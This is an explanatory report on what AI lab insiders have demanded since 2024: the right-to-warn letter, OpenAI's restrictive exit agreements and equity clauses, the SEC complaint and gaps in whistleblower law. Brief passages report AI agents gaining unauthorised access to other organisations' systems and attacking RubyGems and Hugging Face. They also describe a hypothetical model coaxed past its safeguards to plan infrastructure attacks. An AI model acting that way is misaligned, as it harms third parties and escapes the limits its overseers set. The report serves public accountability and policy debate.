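# What AI lab insiders have demanded of their companies: the right to warn, the OpenAI restructuring fight and whistleblower law

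## What do AI lab insiders want changed, and why the companies rather than the technology?

A few companies, known as frontier AI companies or labs, train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google DeepMind makes Gemini; their rivals include Meta and SpaceX. Since 2024 a growing number of current and former employees, or insiders, have publicly criticised the labs and asked for specific changes. They want to be free to warn outsiders about a risk without punishment. Former OpenAI staff opposed a plan to end the nonprofit parent's control of the company. Others have backed laws against retaliation, which means firing or otherwise punishing a worker for raising a concern.

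Until the summer of 2026, nearly all of these demands concerned contracts, boards and disclosure. Few would have stopped anyone from building a more powerful model, even though some insiders think such a model could kill everyone. Jacob Coxon, who built models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could do so by the end of the decade, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Insiders have focused on the companies partly because of what they know as employees, and partly because of what they think makes the technology dangerous.

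### What employees know that outsiders do not

In June 2024 thirteen insiders published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the labs hold much non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the various risks are. They wrote that the labs at the time had only weak duties to share some of this with governments and none to share it with anyone else.

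Test results are the clearest example. Before a release, a lab's staff test the model for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and the company decides how much to publish. Labs also run models they have not released. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, reported on how far Anthropic's own AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated, with a wide margin of error, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The data on internal models made it untenable to argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue exactly that. Some of the findings that had most shaped METR's view of the risk were redacted from the public report.

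News of incidents can also reach the public months late. On 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test in January. Two days later, researchers revealed that OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked the software repository RubyGems in May. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports both cases. The delays don't prove concealment, since a company may itself discover an incident late, but outsiders had no way to ask about either incident.

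The state of the labs' safeguards is also hard to judge from outside. In July 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI graded the labs' published safety plans on 65 criteria, and Google DeepMind replied that the grades left out some of its safety work, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). A company can make that reply to any outsider who works from published documents. METR, by contrast, had non-public material from Anthropic when it examined the company's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. Such access depends on the company's consent. OpenAI likewise let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine internal records after its agents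 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

### Two diagnoses

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about where the danger comes from. One view, the competence diagnosis, is that AI is dangerous because the organisations building it are careless, secretive or badly governed, and that reform could fix these faults. Another, the impossibility diagnosis, is that no organisation, however well run, can reliably control AI far more capable than people.

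David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, clearly illustrates the competence diagnosis. In three and a half years there, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports his complaint that OpenAI releases systems and strengthens the safeguards when problems appear, whereas advanced AI needs the kind of care found in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson first wants the companies to draw on safety expertise from other fields. His other demand would put a condition on AI development as well as change the companies. Before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, he wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, as Mint's *'No place to grow artificial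 minds'* reports.

Nate Soares gives the impossibility diagnosis. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI more intelligent than people. In a July 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", lab employees wrote of buying time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Soares replied that security measures would be futile once recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, had really begun. Mowshowitz reprints the exchange in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Soares compared AI to a bridge whose engineers disagreed over whether its chance of collapse was 2 per cent or 90. The authorities would close such a bridge, he argued, and nobody would think it enough to manage the traffic better.

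The two views differ on whether an imaginary lab with an honest board, open records and no rivals could go ahead. On the competence diagnosis it could, if it was careful. On the impossibility diagnosis those qualities would help only if they led the lab to stop, so the resulting demand is to forbid development. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and strong public support for it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported over 50,000 signatures in its newsletter. Someone who thinks control is merely unsolved could accept the statement's conditions, so signing it does not commit anyone to the strongest form of the impossibility diagnosis.

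Many people combine criticism of the companies with concern about the technology. Coxon accused both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly, but he also said that slowing the race might take agreements between labs or a temporary ban on certain advances. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the labs may be racing towards catastrophe. The July petition asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary. It had 1,224 signatures by the day after its release, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so some employees and at least one chief executive wanted the same thing. One OpenAI signatory said that he was against stopping, while another, Micah Carroll, thought that the world might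 soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. An early count that Mowshowitz quotes put the signatories at roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, and the views of the remaining staff are unknown.

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every lab to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. If that is right, even a well-governed lab would feel pressure from its rivals, so the fault is not in one company's management or entirely in the technology.

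Benton also gives the best reason for starting with the companies, whichever diagnosis is correct. He doubts that the political will to restrain AI will appear while the frontier is "invisible to everyone outside the companies". He therefore asks for stricter reporting of incidents and near misses, minimum standards for safety plans, and independent assessments of whether companies meet them. Those who want a ban also need employees who can speak. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would protect whistleblowers, void any contract that silenced them, and allow inspections of suspected sites based on credible information. It is harder to say whether reforming the companies would be enough.

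### What an employee risks by speaking

Most American workers are employed at will, so their employer may dismiss them at any time for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. A worker who warns a journalist or regulator about a product has no general right to keep the job.

Contracts add to the risk. A non-disclosure agreement forbids an employee to reveal confidential information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based entirely on public facts. LawAI, a group that studies AI law, explains in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that American law generally lets competent adults sign away whatever rights they choose, unless the contract would violate an important public policy. A court may refuse to enforce an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but the employee has to decide whether to speak before knowing what the court will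 do.

Money matters more at the labs than in most workplaces because so much of the pay is equity, a share in the company that is called vested once the employee has earned it. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year therefore depends on the company's value. Self-reported pay is imperfect evidence, but even rough figures show how much employees could lose if a warning lowered that value, and the speaker's colleagues would lose money too. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists such collective rewards among the reasons staff may censor themselves, even with a reviewer the company has invited.

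Ganz and Koch count punitive transfers, withheld promotions, harassment and threats of any of these as retaliation, as well as dismissal. Many lab employees are not US citizens. If they lose their job, they can also lose their visa, and with it the practical chance to fight the case. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers had suffered retaliation, and that fear of it had been a deterrent in over 40 per cent of the cases. The second figure probably understates the deterrent, because the sample includes only people who did speak up.

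Whistleblower law makes exceptions to the employer's freedom to punish. A worker who qualifies can sue or complain to an agency, and may win compensation or the old job back. The remedy usually comes after the harm, and only for a protected disclosure, a report for which the law forbids retaliation. Whether a report counts depends on three things:

- **Who speaks.** A statute may cover employees but leave out contractors, former staff or the outside evaluators who test a lab's models.
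- **About what.** Some statutes protect only reports of lawbreaking, while others also protect reports of danger.
- **To whom.** A manager or a government agency often qualifies. A newspaper usually does not, and even Ganz and Koch, who want strong protections, advise against adding public disclosure to American statutes because it would have no precedent there.

No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has instead protected whistleblowers in particular industries, such as railways and food processing. The main general protection for most lab employees is therefore section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which covers workers who report a violation of any law or regulation, inside the company or to the government.

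### A danger that no law forbids

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) uses a scenario to show where such a statute fails. A lab trains a model that beats its competitors. A routine internal test then shows that, with some coaxing past its safeguards, the model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds protections that its own staff think are easy to get around, misdescribes the test results in public, and puts the model on sale. An employee who has seen the results reports them confidentially to a government agency, and the company fires the employee.

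The employee and the recipient of the report both qualify under Section 1102.5, but the section protects someone who reports a violation, and it is doubtful that the company has committed one. Bullock and Arnold allow that a prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, and the false public statements would be the most obvious basis for it. If the company had made no such statements and had simply released a product its tester thinks unsafe, there would be even less to report. The same gap affects confidential documents. A 2016 federal law gives immunity for passing trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law.

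This would matter less in an older industry, where decades of accidents have led to regulations and a dangerous act is often also illegal. AI has few such rules, so an employee can see a serious hazard long before any law prohibits it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some reports of catastrophic risk even if no law has been broken.

The usual fix is to protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, a phrase already used for federal employees. This would probably cover the employee in this case, who has test results, but it would do less for someone who fears a system that does not exist yet. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that experts disagree so widely about the nature and timing of AI risks that a specific danger may be hard to prove. Bullock and Arnold expect that reports of highly speculative future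 harms would go unprotected. An insider who holds the impossibility diagnosis is therefore in the weakest legal position, because that person wants to report the company's ordinary, lawful business.

LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff, and might spread the knowledge that makes a model dangerous.

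### The main demands, 2024 to 2026

Two of these entries are legislation that took up what insiders had asked for.

- **June 2024:** Thirteen insiders ask the labs for a right to warn about AI risks.
- **April 2025:** Former OpenAI employees oppose the removal of the nonprofit's control over the company.
- **May 2025:** US senators introduce the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect reports of danger as well as of lawbreaking.
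- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53, with protection for certain lab employees who report catastrophic risks.
- **Early 2026:** Google and OpenAI staff urge resistance to US military pressure for looser limits on AI use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.
- **July 2026:** More than 1,200 lab employees ask the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.
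- **September 2026:** Coxon urges lab workers to demand different conditions, and Benton calls for incident reporting and independent checks.
- **October 2026:** Robinson asks for outside safety expertise, and for new science before far more capable systems.
- **8 October 2026:** Three dismissed researchers ask OpenAI to keep its outside auditors and its models open to monitoring, as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports.

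## What were departing OpenAI employees made to sign?

In the spring of 2024, employees leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing their vested equity. Few outsiders knew, because the employees also had to keep the agreement secret. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, described the agreement in Vox on 17 May. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, had resigned that week, and Piper thought the agreement explained why former staff said so little in public. Within a week OpenAI had dropped the threat to equity and most of the bans on criticism. In June, the first request in the right-to-warn letter was that every lab give up such bans.

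### The release

Resigning employees received a letter saying that anyone with vested equity had to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep it. In an ordinary release, a departing worker gives up the right to sue over past events, often in exchange for severance pay. OpenAI (2024) offered no new money in the version that later became public, so employees who signed only kept equity they had already earned.

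Paragraph 14 of the release also barred the employee from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory" statements about OpenAI to anyone in a manner reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. The ban extended to statements about the company's officers, directors and equity holders. It had no exception for true statements and no end date, which is why Piper called it a lifelong ban.

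Paragraph 10 required the employee to keep the terms secret "now and forever". The employee could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, but was liable if any of them told someone else. Piper reported that even admitting the agreement existed was a breach, so outsiders could not distinguish a former employee who had no complaints from one who had signed.

Even after an employee signed, paragraph 11 entitled OpenAI to take back the equity and recover its legal fees if it later established a breach. Most disputes would go to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

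The letter allowed 60 days, but the release became void unless the employee signed it within seven. One employee asked for another week to review the papers, and an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing could affect their equity. Yet paragraph 9 required each employee to affirm that they were signing without duress and had either used a lawyer or chosen not to. Piper notes that putting vested equity at risk is uncommon in Silicon Valley, though non-disclosure agreements are common there.

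### How the company could cancel vested equity

OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell their equity on a stock exchange. They held units in a holding company that corresponded to units in a second company, Aestas, LLC. Each company had its own agreement with its members. The one that became public, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), governed the Aestas units, and its rules on transfers, departures and vesting also applied to staff through the holding company. Under the standard schedule, nothing vested in the first year, a quarter vested on the first anniversary, and the rest vested monthly over the next three years.

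When an employee left, their unvested units lapsed, as they would at most companies. Section 7.5(c), which covered vested units, was unusual. If the former employee did not sign a general release within 60 days, their vested units were reduced to zero as of the day they left, and they had to return any payments received on those units since then.

A general release normally just waives legal claims. But section 7.5(c) also required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so OpenAI could add a ban on criticism and make it a condition of keeping the equity. The section protected a few rights from the release, such as the right to bring claims about anything that happened after the person left, but not the freedom to criticise the company. Employees had accepted the release requirement in the paperwork they signed on joining, before they could know what the release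 would contain.

OpenAI also controlled who could sell their units. Nobody could transfer units without the company's consent, and staff and former staff usually cashed out through tender offers, which were occasional sales to approved buyers. Under section 7.9, the OpenAI entity that managed Aestas set the date, price and number of units for each offer and decided who could take part. A former employee excluded from every tender offer might own units worth millions of dollars and have no way to sell them.

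OpenAI used this power as a threat at least once. After one former employee refused to sign the first release and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent documents in which it no longer threatened to cancel the equity, but warned that people who did not sign would be ineligible for future tender offers. OpenAI could have carried out that threat and still truthfully said that it had never taken anyone's vested equity.

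The agreement also let OpenAI buy out a former employee at any time for cash at fair market value, which would end that person's share in any later growth. OpenAI could cancel the units of someone it removed on listed grounds, a narrower power than some reports described, which had it covering anyone the company dismissed. But one of those grounds was a good-faith finding that keeping the person as a member would be "materially adverse" to the company, and OpenAI could try to apply that to a damaging critic.

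### What Daniel Kokotajlo gave up

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI generally smarter than humans. He refused to sign. In an online comment, he wrote that his equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at about $2 million.

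He said he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. Refusing to sign left him free to call OpenAI reckless, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from publishing internal evidence, such as a test result, to prove it.

Piper reported that Kokotajlo had to surrender the equity. Six days later OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed. If that is right, Kokotajlo made his choice believing he had lost equity that the company had not taken.

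### What Altman said he knew

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources at the company saw this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied only that the statement "reflects reality".

On 18 May Sam Altman, the chief executive, confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He repeated that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote that he had not known about it and should have. Euronews (2024) quotes him as saying "This is on me". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

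Documents that became public a few days later made these accounts harder to accept. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement in April 2023, and his signature appears three times on its last page. Kwon had signed the exit letter with the 60-day condition. Altman's denial could be true, since a chief executive can sign a long equity agreement without reading a clause some fifty pages in. Kwon's signature is more damaging because the exit letter is short and states the condition in plain English. OpenAI did not directly answer when asked how the clauses had got into the equity agreement without Altman's knowledge.

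Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later contradicted Altman in a court declaration. In April 2025, he declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the company's practices and how involved he was in them (Fortune, 2025). The declaration supported a brief by former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor, but he had worked at OpenAI and made this serious accusation under his own name.

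### What OpenAI withdrew, and for whom

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees and showed the message to current staff. The company promised not to cancel any vested units, whether or not the recipient had signed the agreement, according to NBC Los Angeles. *OpenAI Fallout* quotes a report that OpenAI would also not enforce any other non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms. Non-solicitation terms stop former employees from recruiting old colleagues or approaching clients.

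OpenAI said it would remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees who had already signed, unless OpenAI had likewise agreed not to disparage them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees.

OpenAI later described the change more broadly. In a letter of 31 July, it told senators that it had voided the provisions for all current and former employees, according to Warren and Trahan (2024), two Democratic members of Congress. OpenAI may have dropped the exception for mutual agreements by then, or the letter may have been loosely worded. A later account by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, still mentions the exception.

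Former employees kept the confidentiality duties they had accepted on joining. It was also unclear at first how much of the exit agreement still applied. Paragraph 14 separately barred them from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers and staff. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* at first read this as forbidding almost anything that might harm the business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, replied that it was meant only to stop people from stealing business relationships, and the post conceded that he might be right. Because the secrecy clause made it hard to know who was free to speak, the post invited former employees to say publicly that they were not bound, and kept a list.

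OpenAI gave a weaker assurance about tender offers. A spokesperson said former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. This was only a forecast, and the manager's power to choose who could sell did not depend on the exit papers.

### Threats and enforcement

OpenAI maintained throughout that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and neither Piper's report nor the leaked correspondence identifies a case in which it did. But the correspondence shows that the company pressed people to sign by raising the possibility that it would cancel their equity or, later, exclude them from sales.

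The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out. Most of the departing employees signed, which left them with a strong financial reason to stay quiet and unable to explain why. Anyone who hoped a judge or arbitrator would refuse to enforce the terms had to break them first and risk the equity.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024 it emerged that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of investments. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, had written to the SEC's chair on 1 July to ask for an investigation. The letter relied on Rule 21F-17(a), which prohibits companies from impeding people from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns*, 2024).

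KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's law firm, lists four alleged faults in the contracts:

- The bans on disparagement made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep agreements secret even if those agreements themselves broke securities law.
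- Employees had to waive the payments that Congress created to encourage whistleblowers.

The exit release that became public supports some of these allegations better than others. It weakens much of the first two, because although paragraph 12 required the chief operating officer's written consent before an employee disclosed confidential information, paragraph 5 said nothing in the agreement stopped the employee from giving information to a state or federal agency. The fourth allegation looks stronger, because OpenAI had employees give up any money they might recover through an agency's case. The company could reply that one version of the waiver covered only money "from OpenAI", whereas the SEC pays its awards itself, but an employee with a week to decide might not have noticed the difference. The complaint, which Kohn's firm kept confidential, also concerned employment and severance contracts,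 and these may have been more restrictive than this release.

If the terms did impede reports, OpenAI could not easily defend itself by saying that it had never enforced them or had since changed them. In 2015 the SEC sanctioned the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement, although KBR had agreed to correct the wording and to contact the employees who had signed it. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan paid $18 million for breaking the same rule. Kohn wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and present staff that they had a right to report. The rule would still have been of limited use to someone worried about a dangerous model, because it covers only reports of securities violations, such as a false statement to investors.

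OpenAI pointed to the changes it had already made. After Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman, a spokesperson said the company's whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any national, federal, state or local agency, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI also told senators that its employee handbook allowed such reports. Warren and Trahan asked which document would prevail if the handbook and an employee's contract conflicted. Their question was fair because an employee can be sued for breaking a contract, whatever the handbook promises.

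Grassley (2024) had also asked how many requests OpenAI had received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities, whether it had allowed each disclosure, and how many SEC investigations it had faced. Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024) reports that the SEC would not confirm receiving a complaint. If the agency looked into the contracts and closed the case without a penalty, the public would not normally hear of it.

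## What did the 2024 right-to-warn letter ask for?

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI dropped its threat to former employees' equity, thirteen insiders asked every frontier AI company to accept the four principles in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The first would rule out the kind of exit agreement that OpenAI had just abandoned. The others dealt with what employees could do with confidential information about a danger, which OpenAI's retreat had not addressed. The signatories wrote that, in some circumstances, an employee should be able to make such information public without punishment.

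### Who signed

Eleven of the thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda of DeepMind. Of the six who stayed anonymous, four still worked at OpenAI. Nanda was the only person to sign by name while employed at one of the two companies. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*, Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at DeepMind or at Anthropic, his previous employer, and had signed partly to show that the demand was not just about OpenAI.

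Kokotajlo and Ziegler organised the letter. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* recounts that Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, approached Kokotajlo after the Vox story about the exit agreements and represented the group without charge. Three of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. The signatories were a small fraction of OpenAI's current and former staff, so the letter is poor evidence of what the rest thought.

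### The argument

The signatories began by warning of dangers ranging from worse inequality to human extinction. The letter's notes quote OpenAI's promise to "operate as if these risks are existential", and similar admissions from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also cite several governments, and researchers who worry about present harms such as biased algorithms that deny people health care. Hilton hoped for support from both these researchers and people worried about catastrophe. Employees who know about either kind of harm need much the same protection.

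The signatories also argued that the companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not overcome them. OpenAI was the obvious example. Its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but could not enforce the decision. Most of the staff threatened to quit, and within five days he was back and most of the directors were leaving. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) points out that the staff's equity would be worth millions if the company kept growing.

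If boards are weak, and companies have to tell governments little and the public nothing, employees are among the few people who can hold a company to account. But their confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the company, and whistleblower law mostly protects reports of illegal acts. The signatories therefore concluded that the companies should promise not to punish people who warn of risks.

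Hilton made a narrower argument in a thread that Mowshowitz reprints. He wrote that the public relies mainly on the companies' voluntary commitments and has no good way to tell whether the companies keep them. He thought OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published plan for testing models for dangerous abilities, was thorough and well drafted. But he said the teams carrying it out might not get enough time, and an employee who saw OpenAI break a commitment would have nobody outside the company to tell.

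The argument is awkward because the signatories did not trust the companies to share information voluntarily, yet asked them for another voluntary promise. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, replies that the principles show where company policy and the law should go, and that employees and the public should be able to tell whether a company broadly respects them. He has a point. A promise not to punish critics is easier to check than a promise to test carefully, because at least the person punished will know that the company has broken it.

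The signatories also wrote that they were hopeful scientists, policymakers and the public could help reduce the risks adequately. That puts the letter close to the competence diagnosis. None of the four principles would require a company to stop training a model or even delay one.

### Criticism, reporting and open debate

Suppose a company has publicly promised that before it releases any new model, it will test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. A week after a launch, an engineer learns from internal records that nobody ran the test.

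The case is invented, but several insiders have described the pressures that could produce it. Saunders told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that OpenAI often gave customers a release date before working out how much safety work to do, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024). Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board after Altman's return, cited press reports that Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the approval of a safety board it had set up with OpenAI.

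Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". That phrase is broad enough to cover barring a critic from share sales as well as cancelling equity. This would free people to voice opinions and repeat public facts. The engineer could resign, point out that the company's safety report contains no result for the weapons test, and call the launch reckless, but she could not say that nobody ran the test, because she knows that only from confidential records.

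Under the second principle, the company would set up an anonymous way for current and former employees to report concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The anonymity would have to be "verifiable", so that employees would not have to trust the company's assurance that it could not identify them.

Saunders wants all the recipients to get the report at the same time, because a company's leaders have a reason to play down problems and someone without that conflict should see the evidence too. In his example of a good system, a report goes to every director, to an official at a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission if relevant, and to a technical expert at a government body with no regulatory powers. His example of a bad system is a phone line to one director, who can identify the caller and suppress anything embarrassing.

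The engineer could use such a system to send the test plan and launch schedule, even if they contained trade secrets, because the recipients would have to keep them confidential. Anonymity would protect her less if only three people knew about the missing test.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of losing his job at OpenAI shows why the signatories wanted more than a route to the board. He says he sent the directors, who were supposed to oversee the company, a memo about weak security after a serious incident, and received an official warning for it. OpenAI later fired him, officially for leaking information, but he says he was told that the memo was why he was fired rather than warned again. Mowshowitz stresses that this is one side of the story, though OpenAI had not publicly disputed it more than a week later.

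The third principle asks for "a culture of open criticism". Employees could raise concerns about risk openly, including with the public, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stayed protected. Following this principle depends more on managers than on contracts. In an example Saunders gives, a company would break it by inviting staff to post every month about how their safety work is going, "warts and all", and then quietly reprimanding anyone who posts bad news. A company would also break it by firing an employee for a paper that used public information to criticise the AI industry. The principle would not protect an employee who used the monthly post to attack her manager.

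A company could also break this principle in ways that are nearly impossible to prove. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who founded METR, listed some of a lab's informal powers in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. A lab can become a little less keen to collaborate with a critic, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against them, or make life harder for their colleagues.

It is unclear how much the engineer could say under the third principle. Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, meaning technical information that could help another organisation copy a system, from the much larger body of information that a company merely keeps private. He thinks employees should be free to disclose the second kind if it bears on a risk. Nobody can copy a model by learning that it missed a test, so on his reading the engineer could publish that fact at once. But the third principle mentions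 only raising "concerns", and if it already allowed such disclosures, the fourth would add little except permission to release trade secrets. A company's lawyers would probably prefer a narrower reading, under which the engineer could say that she was worried about testing but not why.

### When an employee could go public

The fourth principle asks the company to promise not to retaliate against anyone who publicly shares confidential information about a risk "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if the company had one, and should never release more confidential information than necessary. If the company had no such process, employees would remain free to take their concerns directly to the public.

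Saunders gives the example of a company whose rules allow it 30 days to tell an anonymous employee how it will deal with a concern. The employee, Eve, hears nothing in that time. She then talks to a reporter, keeping the confidential details to a minimum. In the case of the skipped test, the engineer could tell the reporter that the company had broken its promise, without revealing how the model works. The company could not fire or sue her for doing so. She would not have this protection if she ignored the reporting process and posted an angry thread full of technical secrets.

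The signatories defined an "adequate" process as one that reaches the board, regulators and an independent organisation, so an internal hotline would not be enough, however well the company ran it. Until a company set up such a process, its employees could go directly to the press. A company that feared leaks would have a good reason to set one up, and Mowshowitz thinks this is the point of the letter. Saunders expects that nobody would need the right to go public if the other processes were fair and responsive.

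The signatories did not define when the process has failed or say who decides. Silence for 30 days is an easy case. It is harder to judge if the company replies on day 20 that a different test covered the same danger, and the engineer thinks that test was far too weak. Saunders says companies should not retaliate against an employee who goes public "claiming the process has failed", which leaves the decision largely to the employee.

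An independent organisation would be most useful at this point because it could examine both tests. If it sided with the company, the engineer would find it hard to argue that the process had failed. If it sided with her, it might be able to warn the public itself. Saunders wants this organisation to be credible enough to say publicly that it has received confidential concerns and thinks a company is behaving irresponsibly on some issue, without releasing the details or documents.

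### Leaks, trust and false alarms

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, told the signatories that they were making a serious error. He agreed that whistleblower protections are necessary, but he argued that information from a frontier lab can itself be dangerous and that the letter would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to release it on their own judgement. He would have accepted a request limited to discussing risk without confidential material.

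"Carte blanche" is an exaggeration, given the conditions in the fourth principle. Achiam's narrower version would also be useless to the engineer, since the fact that nobody ran the test is itself confidential. His point about trade secrets is stronger. According to Saunders, the fourth principle covers all confidential information related to a concern, so ultimately only the employee's restraint would protect the design of a model. The signatories could have excluded trade secrets without weakening the principle much, because the public seldom needs to know how a model works to understand that a company has been careless. The exception would be a company that adopted a secret training method that made its models harder to monitor, since the trade secret would itself be the danger.

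Legislators have since dealt with leaks by restricting who may receive a report. Bullock and Arnold explain that the federal bill of May 2025 would protect disclosures to government officials or inside the company, but not to journalists or watchdog groups. That makes leaks to competitors less likely, but it also gives up most of the fourth principle. An engineer whom officials ignored would have no other protected way to report outside the company.

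Achiam also worried about trust. He wrote that lab leaders had for years allowed, and even supported, their staff talking openly about AI catastrophe, as long as nobody shared confidential information. If safety researchers reserved the right to share it, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed. She said colleagues included her in discussions before launches, even though they knew she might delay or stop a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

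Askell's experience addresses only part of Achiam's concern, because she was describing objections raised inside the company and he was worried about what people might say outside it. Senate testimony from Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, is harder for him to answer. She said that tech companies usually leave their responsible-AI staff "out of the room" when making critical decisions about a technology, according to Hendrix. If she is right, safety staff have less access to lose than Achiam supposed.

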